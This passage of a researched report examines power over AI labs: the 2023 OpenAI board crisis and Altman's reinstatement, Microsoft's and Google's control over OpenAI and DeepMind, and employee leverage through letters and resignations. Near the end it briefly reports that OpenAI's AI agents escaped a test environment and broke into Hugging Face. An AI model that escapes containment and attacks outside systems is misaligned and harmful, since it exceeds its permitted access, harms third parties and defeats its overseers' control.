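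On Monday, November 20, OpenAI's staff published a letter telling the directors that their actions had shown them to be "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft group, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

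Counts of the signatures differ, partly because people kept signing. Press reports put the number at about 500 when the letter appeared and more than 700 by the end of the day, from a staff of about 770. The summary of Murati's deposition says over 750 but does not give the size of the staff. The exact final number is uncertain, but all the later counts come to more than nine in ten employees.

On Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed in principle to rehire Altman, and OpenAI announced this late that evening. Many accounts give the date as Wednesday, November 22, because it was already past midnight on the East Coast. OpenAI's summary of the later review refers to "the November 21 decision". Altman formally resumed the job on November 29.

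Under the agreement, Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, who stayed on, Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, and the new board promised an independent review. In the message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee" and thanked the three researchers for rejoining.

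### The directors could have refused

Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, so the three independent directors could have outvoted Sutskever after he changed sides. Nobody had the legal power to remove them, so they could have kept Shear in place and let the staff leave.

At least one director, Helen Toner, was willing to consider the destruction of OpenAI. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her reply angered staff, who quoted it in their letter, but it was defensible as a statement about a charity, because one can imagine circumstances in which closing the company would benefit humanity. Sutskever said he could imagine them too, in an extreme hypothetical case, but that in November 2023 his answer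 was "definitely" no.

So the directors could either give way or keep control of a company that might soon have almost no staff. Five things, some more important than others, made the second option unattractive.

### A job for everyone

Microsoft's offer would have let the whole staff move together to one company, under the same leaders and with enough chips to continue their work.

The letter also made it safer for each person to leave. Suppose a researcher wants to work wherever most of her colleagues do, because a half-empty laboratory can't train a large model. She stays if she expects 10% of them to leave, but if she sees that 90% have signed, she prepares to go. Her own signature makes the next person more likely to do the same, so after the first few hundred people had signed, the rest didn't need to be especially brave.

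Signing the staff letter didn't commit anyone to resign, though, because it said only that signatories "may" do so. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the threat to move to Microsoft only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up there, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. The board gave way before anybody had to move, so it is impossible to know how many others felt the same.

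Without Microsoft's collective job offer, the dismissal might well have lasted. Brockman and the three researchers resigned before Microsoft offered anyone a job, so the company would still have lost important people. Others could have found work at competing laboratories, but they would have left in small groups over several weeks, and the directors could have tried to persuade some of them to stay. This is the strongest evidence in the case for the prediction that whether a decision survives depends on the outside options of the people it angers.

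### The share sale

Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. A collapse in the company's value could have cost a long-serving engineer more than a decade's salary. The independent directors held no equity, so they had no personal money at risk.

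The sale gave staff a reason to want Altman back but not to join Microsoft, because anyone who left would probably have lost the money from selling unless Microsoft made up the difference. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised OpenAI's staff roles that matched their compensation, which made their threat to leave more believable. It is less clear whether Microsoft would have paid several hundred people what they expected from the sale.

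The result would probably have been the same without a pending sale. Staff would still have owned stakes in a company that looked likely to collapse, and many were loyal to Altman or wanted to keep their team together. Campbell's reason for signing had nothing to do with money. Sutskever testified that on that Saturday he had not been concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer stopped him from saying how much it was worth, but by the time of the trial he put it at about $7 billion. The sale probably made the staff more united and more impatient, which mattered because the directors had only days to win people over.

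### Microsoft's weekend

Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and was "pretty surprised, to say the least". He thought a director should have called him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and main partner. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors and suspected "jealousies". He said he wanted to "hang on to the band", and he spent the weekend reassuring customers and trying to hire Altman and Brockman before they could start their own company or join Google or Musk.

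How far Nadella pushed for Altman's return is disputed. Nadella denied demanding it and said he was trying to stabilize OpenAI. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called Microsoft instrumental in Altman's return. The American Bazaar describes Nadella as feeling that he had to be the adult in the room and help Altman return to the leadership. These accounts are largely compatible. Once Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees, Nadella didn't need to demand anything, because the board could see that employees could leave for Microsoft if it refused to negotiate.

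Microsoft also had protection that an ordinary investor lacks. Nadella told the court that if OpenAI imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear." Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a license to its technology, so former OpenAI researchers at Microsoft could have built on much of their earlier work.

If Nadella had announced on Friday night that Microsoft would work with whichever chief executive the board appointed, and would not hire OpenAI's staff, the directors would have been in a far stronger position. Altman could have raised money for a new company, but he would have needed months to assemble chips on the same scale. Nadella feared that employees would leave en masse, and if they did, he wanted them at Microsoft. He had little reason to risk losing them for directors who had not told him what they were doing.

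### Silence about the reasons

The directors gave staff a single sentence of explanation and never showed them or Microsoft the examples they had been collecting. Nadella said the board's explanation "just didn't sort of suffice" for dismissing a chief executive on whom Microsoft depended, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," as Piedmont Exedra reported.

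The directors had reasons for caution. The screenshots would have identified Murati as a source, some of the claims were secondhand, and publishing accusations of lying risked a lawsuit. But if they had explained themselves on Friday, fewer people might have signed the letter on Monday, and Nadella might have hesitated.

But the conduct of Murati and Sutskever suggests that disclosure would not have saved the decision. Murati had supplied the evidence and Sutskever had written it up, yet both ended up working for Altman's return. Murati said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever, who had argued for termination, told the jury that he "didn't want it to be destroyed". Neither had decided that the complaints were false. By Monday most staff were worried about whether the company would survive, and a list of Altman's faults would not have addressed that worry.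 To do much good, the board would have had to explain its decision before the revolt gathered speed, and even then the explanation would probably have done more to reduce the number of signatures than to change the result.

### Three chief executives in one weekend

In its Friday statement, the board expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati and anticipated "a seamless transition". Two days later the directors had to replace her with Shear because she was trying to bring Altman back. Shear also helped negotiate Altman's return, and Altman thanked him in a message to staff for "a key and constructive role in helping us reach this outcome".

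Murati's position would have been difficult for anybody. She had given Sutskever damaging material about Altman, but she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. The directors seem to have treated her complaints as support for his removal. They needed a successor who had agreed beforehand to defend the decision and whom the researchers already trusted. The merger call suggests that by Saturday the directors were considering outsiders for chief executive, although they had appointed Murati on Friday.

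Such a successor would have improved the board's chances more than a fuller explanation could have. Researchers who were unsure about leaving would have had someone to stay for, and Nadella would have had someone to deal with. But the directors probably could not have found one. Anybody senior enough to reassure the staff worked closely with Altman, and sounding out several candidates would have risked warning him. In terms of the theory of managerial entrenchment, he had become hard to replace, whether or not he had intended it. The directors dismissed him anyway, which counts against the prediction that boards are less willing to dismiss someone so hard to replace. Most likely, they underestimated how hard it would be. Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI every day, had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

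### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of two new directors, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the November 17 statement accurately described the directors' decision and their reasons. The directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman and had believed that dismissing him would ease internal management problems. Taylor added that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). But WilmerHale also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners and employees, conducting a full inquiry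 or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and reinstated him as a director.

A board doesn't need to prove that a chief executive's conduct requires dismissal, so that last finding matters less than it seems to. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, and WilmerHale agreed that OpenAI's board had lost that trust. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. He also said that failing to give directors complete and reliable information was unacceptable.

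The summary states that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. According to the testimony, however, Sutskever accused Altman in his report of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", and McCauley worried about whether the board was exercising real oversight when the stakes for safety were about to rise. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the directors do not seem to have thought that a particular product was dangerous, but they doubted that they would find out if one were.

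The more serious objections concern the scope and secrecy of the review. On thezvi's reading of the *New Yorker* investigation, the inquiry was limited to possible crimes and did not examine the wider question of Altman's honesty. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that the lack of disclosure had shocked them. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

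The committee's independence was also open to question because its two members had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. This doesn't prove bias, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he added that he was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity. Outsiders have the same difficulty because they can't check a summary of a few paragraphs against 30,000 unpublished documents.

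### Who blocked the dismissal and who chose the new board

Microsoft and OpenAI's staff were able to block the dismissal that week by making it too damaging to maintain. This did not give them control of the company, because other people had more say in choosing the next directors.

| Step | Dismissing Altman | Replacing the board |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Sutskever and the independent directors | Altman's side and the old directors, in negotiation, with suggestions from staff and Microsoft |
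| Ratification | Four directors, by 4–0 | The outgoing directors |
| Implementation | Murati and then Shear, neither of whom could keep the staff without Altman | The new directors, whom staff and Microsoft accepted |
| Monitoring | Staff and Microsoft, from outside and with little information | A review overseen by two of the new directors |

The old directors could not keep Altman out, but they could set conditions for his return because only they could lawfully reinstate him and appoint their own successors. Staff had demanded in their letter that every current director resign, yet D'Angelo stayed. The directors also kept Altman and Brockman off the new board and obtained a review.

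The staff had some influence over the choice of directors. Their letter had suggested Taylor and Hurd; Taylor became chair, but Hurd did not join the board. The letter may not be why Taylor was chosen, since the staff may have suggested someone both sides were already discussing.

In 2026 the court released a text conversation between Nadella, Altman, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, that shows Microsoft's influence. When Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, came up as a possible director, Scott replied with a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game executive, until Nadella pointed out his ties to Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their links to competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates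 Foundation, who became a director in March 2024.

Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his advice. Asked what recourse Microsoft would have if it did, he answered, "None," The American Bazaar reported. He was right that Microsoft had no legal rights over the nonprofit's board. But his advice was hard to ignore, because Altman was consulting his main investor about who should supervise him just after that investor had shown it could hire his entire staff. The messages don't establish that Microsoft chose the board. Desmond-Hellmann joined almost four months later, alongside two other new directors, and no public evidence shows whether Nadella's suggestion was the reason.

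### Bad execution or a bad structure

Some people think that the structure was sound but four inexperienced directors misused it, and that a nonprofit board can dismiss a popular founder if it prepares properly. Parts of the 2026 testimony support this view. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had not checked the claims in his memo, and nobody had secured a successor or warned Microsoft. A more careful board could have hired its own lawyers to interview Murati and others, given Altman a chance to answer, and presented staff with a new chief executive and a clear explanation on the same day.

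McCauley, by contrast, testified that the board she had joined, which she understood to be "structured to resist pressure from investors", depended on the leadership to keep directors informed. If the directors had questioned Altman's colleagues, he might have found out, and Sutskever was convinced that he would then make the matter disappear. This belief may have been unfair to Altman, but it explains the haste and secrecy that WilmerHale criticized, which were partly a response to the board's dependence on the people it was supposed to oversee.

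Even if the board had prepared better, the staff would still have held their equity and Microsoft would still have controlled its computing power. The directors could remove Altman by a vote, but they needed the cooperation of people who had formally agreed to put the charity's purposes first and who stood to lose a great deal if the board acted on those purposes.

The board handled the dismissal so badly that the case can't show whether a well-run one would have succeeded. With an independent inquiry and a willing successor, the directors might have kept enough of the staff, particularly if Nadella had heard their reasons before he made his offer. But a board that has to get all of this right, in secret and at the first attempt, has much less power to dismiss a chief executive than its bylaws suggest.

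## What an owner or main investor can decide: Google with DeepMind, Microsoft with OpenAI

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's directors in November 2023, but its offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff helped reverse the directors' decision to fire Sam Altman. Google owns DeepMind, the London AI laboratory it bought for $600 million in January 2014, so its control is simpler. The founders of both laboratories wanted outside money and chips, but also wanted to keep control of the most powerful technology they might build.

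### What DeepMind signed

Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's three founders, spent much of 2013 negotiating its sale to Google. For *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson spoke to 25 people about the laboratory, most of them anonymously. One said that in the year before the acquisition the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, so that Google could not take it over on its own. Another source said all three founders sat on the panel. Five years later the members' names were still secret, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

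If this account is right, Google made a real but narrow concession. The agreement dealt with AGI, which did not exist, and Google kept its ordinary rights as sole shareholder over the rest of the business. It is unclear who would have judged whether a system counted as AGI. The agreement would also have been awkward to enforce. If Google had broken it, DeepMind's directors would have had to sue their own shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace directors who try that.

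Google used its ordinary rights as an owner in 2018, when it decided to absorb DeepMind Health. Mustafa Suleyman, another of the founders, had set up the unit two years earlier to build software that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He had written that patient data would "at no stage" be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and he had appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known outsiders. Google announced its own health division on November 8, 2018, and the news that DeepMind Health would join it came five days later. DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. It said everyone had agreed to the merger and no hospital's contract would move to Google without that hospital's consent.

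The panel could not have prevented this. One member, Mike Bracken, had already quit in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed, though DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that its members held DeepMind to account more radically than directors could, because they owed it no confidentiality. That made them useful critics, but the hospitals had more power because they could refuse to transfer their contracts.

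### The talks that ended in 2021

For years DeepMind's managers also negotiated for a looser legal tie to Google. Their proposals included a legal structure that nonprofit groups use and, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a partial spin-out. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. In late April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. He also announced that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

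The Verge reported that Google objected that independence made no sense after all the money it had put into the laboratory. This is a secondhand account of Google's reasoning. Hassabis's views are easier to find because he spoke with Sebastian Mallaby for more than thirty hours for a book, *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. It is unclear whether the 2014 agreement was still in force when the talks ended. No evidence has emerged that Google ever signed a contract for a separate legal structure.

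Two years before the talks ended, Hodson thought the loyalty of DeepMind's researchers gave Hassabis considerable power over Google. Hundreds of the world's most sought-after AI experts worked at DeepMind, and Google would rather have them there than at Facebook or Apple. Rajan and Zingales trace power inside companies to scarce resources, which implies that Google should have been eager to keep the researchers happy.

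But an independent DeepMind would have needed another source of funding. In 2017 it lost £282 million and spent £200 million on staff. It billed other companies in Google's group £54 million for its services. It also needed Google's computing power. A new backer would have had to supply both the money and the computing power, and would probably have wanted some control in return.

The researchers' alternatives did not help much either. Facebook or Apple could have matched their salaries, but moving there would only have replaced one corporate owner with another. OpenAI's staff were better placed in November 2023, because they wanted to work under Altman again and Microsoft could offer them that. Hodson thought Hassabis was unlikely to leave, because he cared about money mainly as a means of building AGI. A source close to the company also said that Alphabet, Google's parent, had made the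 founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

Google had also given DeepMind's researchers little reason to revolt. Until at least 2019 it had mostly left their research alone, and the pay was good. Being hard to replace probably helped the researchers get that freedom, though it wasn't enough to get them a separate company. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up its response to ChatGPT. Hassabis, who had lost the argument about DeepMind's structure, now runs the larger combined laboratory.

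### What Microsoft got for $13 billion

OpenAI's founders sought money to pay for computing power. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever said in court, according to Courthouse News. Altman told the same jury that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But when the founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, Musk insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests, and they could not agree. Musk left the board in early 2018.

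Microsoft accepted less control over OpenAI than Google has over DeepMind. It invested $1 billion in 2019, about $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and that the governance of AGI was reserved for the nonprofit. But each investment came with rights to technology as well as a financial return, and Piedmont Exedra's report of Nadella's testimony lists several rights that gave Microsoft influence.

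Microsoft's license, which the contract called exclusive, let it build and sell products based on OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the right to sell its own. An exclusive license makes it harder for a laboratory to find a second such partner, because it cannot offer a rival cloud company the same rights. The license also protects the investor if the relationship fails. Only a few Microsoft teams had access to the models' code and weights, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Lokmat Times. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* reported that Nadella had boasted in 2023 that "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything." He had also described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer asked about this, Nadella said he had been talking about the technology.

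Microsoft built supercomputers to OpenAI's needs and ran OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A supplier in that position can influence which models a laboratory trains, and when, through what it agrees to build. Cutting off an existing supply of computing power is a much cruder way to apply pressure. Microsoft would have risked a lawsuit, harmed its own products and lost a good customer. Microsoft's revenue from the partnership had reached nearly $9.5 billion by March 2025, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*.

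Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it may place one for every ten people who work there, or 300 at a company of 3,000. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these employees make the investor more likely to be informed without relying on reports from OpenAI's management, and OpenAI's own directors had no comparable arrangement.

Finally, Microsoft had a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. This right is weaker than a veto, but it gives an investor advance notice and a chance to object before plans are final. Microsoft got no warning of Altman's dismissal, so either the right did not cover the choice of OpenAI's leaders, or the directors disregarded it and Microsoft saw no point in suing.

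### The Deployment Safety Board

The two companies also reviewed new models together. In its response to the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later deployment in other products. The reviewers' work included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process. It is unclear who sat on the board, how many seats each company had, or whether one company could outvote the other.

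Microsoft and OpenAI each had a formal say in the other's releases. Three disputes cast doubt on how well this worked.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. Altman has attributed such complaints to misunderstandings. If Toner was right, the joint board did not approve everything automatically, though it may not have reviewed the other two yet.

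The release in India is the most serious of the three for Microsoft. Former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 there through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. Years earlier, Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* had described evidence that a Bing chatbot was having serious problems in India in late 2022. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that the episode became one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal, because he had not told the directors about it. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central.

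If Campbell's account is accurate, OpenAI's main investor broke a rule it had helped write. Microsoft had the model and the search engine, so it could proceed with the release without any action from OpenAI. The joint board could stop such a release only if Microsoft's staff waited for the board's decision.

The last dispute concerns whether a later model needed a review at all. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from the Deployment Safety Board, according to Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reported. The evidence for a missing review is much weaker than the evidence for a false statement. Sutskever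 admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through the process, and Murati said the model she was asked about did get its review. The false statement would still matter, because an executive who believed it would have had no reason to arrange a review.

In the disputes over India and the enhancements, the nonprofit's directors depended on Altman to tell them what a joint committee had approved. The committee could have sent regular reports directly to the directors with almost no effort.

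### The 2025 agreement and other suppliers

Microsoft's first contracts with OpenAI capped its financial return and gave it no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a new agreement removed the cap and gave Microsoft rights to post-AGI technology. After the restructuring, Microsoft held 27% of the company, slightly more than the foundation's share, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, although only the foundation can appoint directors. Nadella defended these gains by saying that Microsoft had taken the risk.

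Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's leaders regarded the conversion as essential. This gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest existing investor, a strong bargaining position. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit, but by 2025 that protection had become negotiable.

The two companies also announced that Microsoft would give up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing supply, so OpenAI could take new business to a competitor without offering it to Microsoft first. They remained closely tied, because OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. By the end of 2025 OpenAI also had large contracts with Oracle and Amazon, so it loses less if one supplier refuses to build its next cluster.

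Microsoft has been reducing its dependence on OpenAI. Bu's *微软CEO深度访谈* summarizes, in Chinese, a June 2026 interview in which Nadella presented AI models that Microsoft had built from scratch. He said a large cloud business could not rely on a single AI laboratory as its main customer, because the leading laboratories would eventually build their own infrastructure. He also said Microsoft could have easily made money by selling raw chip capacity to a number of new laboratories, but had declined and kept the capacity for its business customers, its own applications and its own research. This budget decision left those laboratories with one fewer way to train a large model.

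### Does whoever pays for the chips decide?

Microsoft paid for OpenAI's computing power but did not have powers over the laboratory comparable to Google's over DeepMind, so paying for computing power is not enough to control a laboratory.

| Decision | Google over DeepMind | Microsoft over OpenAI, before October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the laboratory | Google could replace the leaders as sole shareholder. | Microsoft had no vote, but it could try to hire the leaders and staff. |
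| How the laboratory is organized | Google absorbed the health team and later merged the laboratory with its own. | Microsoft could not reorganize OpenAI. |
| Who uses the technology | Google could use anything short of AGI, if the 2014 agreement held. | Microsoft could use anything short of AGI under its license. |
| How much computing power there is | Google set the budget. | The two companies negotiated it. |

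Most of the difference comes from ownership. Google could order two laboratories to merge, whereas the closest Microsoft could come was hiring OpenAI's people one by one. The morning after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft set up a subsidiary to employ anyone who followed him and to take over their equity. One of OpenAI's co-founders estimated that this would have cost about $25 billion, according to NDTV.

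Musk's experience is also hard to reconcile with the claim. He asked for control in return for his support, but OpenAI's other founders went on without him and found an investor that asked for less. A funder can demand more when fewer others could supply the same thing. In 2019 very few companies could build a supercomputer for a small laboratory with no product, and there are still few that can.

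The claim is more accurate about the terms on which a laboratory exists. Google refused to let DeepMind leave, and Microsoft won rights to AGI that OpenAI had previously withheld. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had gained more access and control with each investment. The jury never decided whether Microsoft had thereby helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

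An owner or main investor may have little say in a laboratory's day-to-day decisions. Google left DeepMind's research program largely to Hassabis for years, and there is little public evidence that Microsoft chose what OpenAI trained. A funder has the most influence when a laboratory needs a bigger computer and has nobody else to ask. If the leading laboratories build their own data centers, as Nadella expects, they will need a cloud company's consent less often, but they will have to raise money from lenders and shareholders who will want their own terms.

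## What employees can force, and how automation may change it

Employees can put pressure on an AI developer by withholding their work, much as investors and cloud companies do by withholding money or chips. OpenAI's staff helped get Altman reinstated in November 2023 by threatening to stop working for the company, but most staff protests achieve far less. How much employees can force depends mainly on four conditions.

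To force a company to change a decision, employees must be hard to replace, because the company can ignore an engineer's resignation if it can hire somebody as good next month. They must act together, because losing a whole team may end a project that losing one researcher would only delay. They need an acceptable place to go, or management won't believe their threat to leave. They must also act before the decision is final. Staff can stop a contract that is up for renewal, but they can't recall a model once the company has published its weights.

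These conditions determine how much a protest can hurt the company. Management also considers what it would lose by giving in, so even employees with little leverage may win a concession when that loss is small.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their shares if they kept the right to criticize the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper of Vox, who described an exit agreement that banned criticism for life and forbade leavers from even admitting that it existed. Under a separation letter, leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity, which they had already earned. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that this equity was potentially worth millions of dollars for some of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that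 spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

The day after Piper's first article, Altman apologized. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on his claim that he hadn't known. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, and Business Insider noted the conflict with his apology. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the separation letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisclosure agreement. Kwon told staff that the company had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault.

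Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have prepared. If he didn't, the drafters had the real authority over the terms and he only ratified them. Kwon and Yoon would find it harder to claim they hadn't read the threat, because their letter stated it in plain language.

OpenAI dropped the threat within days and began releasing former employees from their promises not to criticize it. The agreements had worked because those who had signed could not warn those who hadn't. Once Vox published the terms, every employee with equity, including researchers OpenAI badly needed, knew they would get the same letter if they left. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another of its best-known researchers, had resigned that week.

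OpenAI also gave up little by conceding. It said it had never used the clause, and a California employment lawyer had told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual", so a court might well have refused to enforce it. There is no sign that staff threatened to walk out. Their likely anger gave the company a reason to act quickly, but a leak to a journalist started the process.

### Google and the Pentagon

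Google's employees won a more expensive concession in 2018. Several thousand of them signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

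The protesters met all four conditions fairly well. AI engineers were scarce, thousands of colleagues had signed, other technology companies wanted to hire them, and the contract's renewal was still undecided. The contract was also tiny compared with Google's advertising business, so the company had little to lose by giving it up.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Hassabis and a colleague defended the new version by arguing that democracies should lead AI development. In 2018 employees had stopped Google from renewing one contract, but protecting the promise would have required continued pressure, and no employee had a contractual right to enforce it. An engineer who objected in 2025 also had fewer places to go, because OpenAI and Anthropic had started working with the American military too.

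Staff at competing companies have since tried to act together. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers in 2026 to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let it use the technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. When a customer can buy from a competitor, employees who stop their own company from selling change only which company makes the sale.

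### "Pacing the Frontier"

The same difficulty explains the unusual form of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest staff letter of that year. Published on July 28, it warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

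The letter's only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any employer to slow down, and the signatories did not threaten to leave. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

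*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the list of signatories from the first day, when it had 1,134 names. The total reached 1,224 a day later, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, afterwards quoted a count of 1,324. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI employees. More OpenAI employees had signed the letter of November 2023, when the company was much smaller.

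The letter distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down, spoke of "pacing" rather than a pause, and avoided spelling out the worst dangers, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This careful wording meant that people with quite different views of the risk could sign it, as could senior managers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Even so, 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

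OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These commitments were a substantial step, but they were not what the letter had requested, and several other events had occurred between the letter and the commitments.

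The letter shows that employees of rival companies can act together, but it is little evidence that they can overrule management, because much of management agreed with them. A researcher who leaves one leading laboratory for another can hurt her old employer, but she won't slow the industry down, since she takes her skills to a competitor. Staff who want every company to go slower would have to leave the field in large numbers or persuade governments to act, and the signatories chose to ask a government. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

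### Resigning in protest

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He said the laboratories were racing toward self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision and that his warnings caught the attention of lawmakers.

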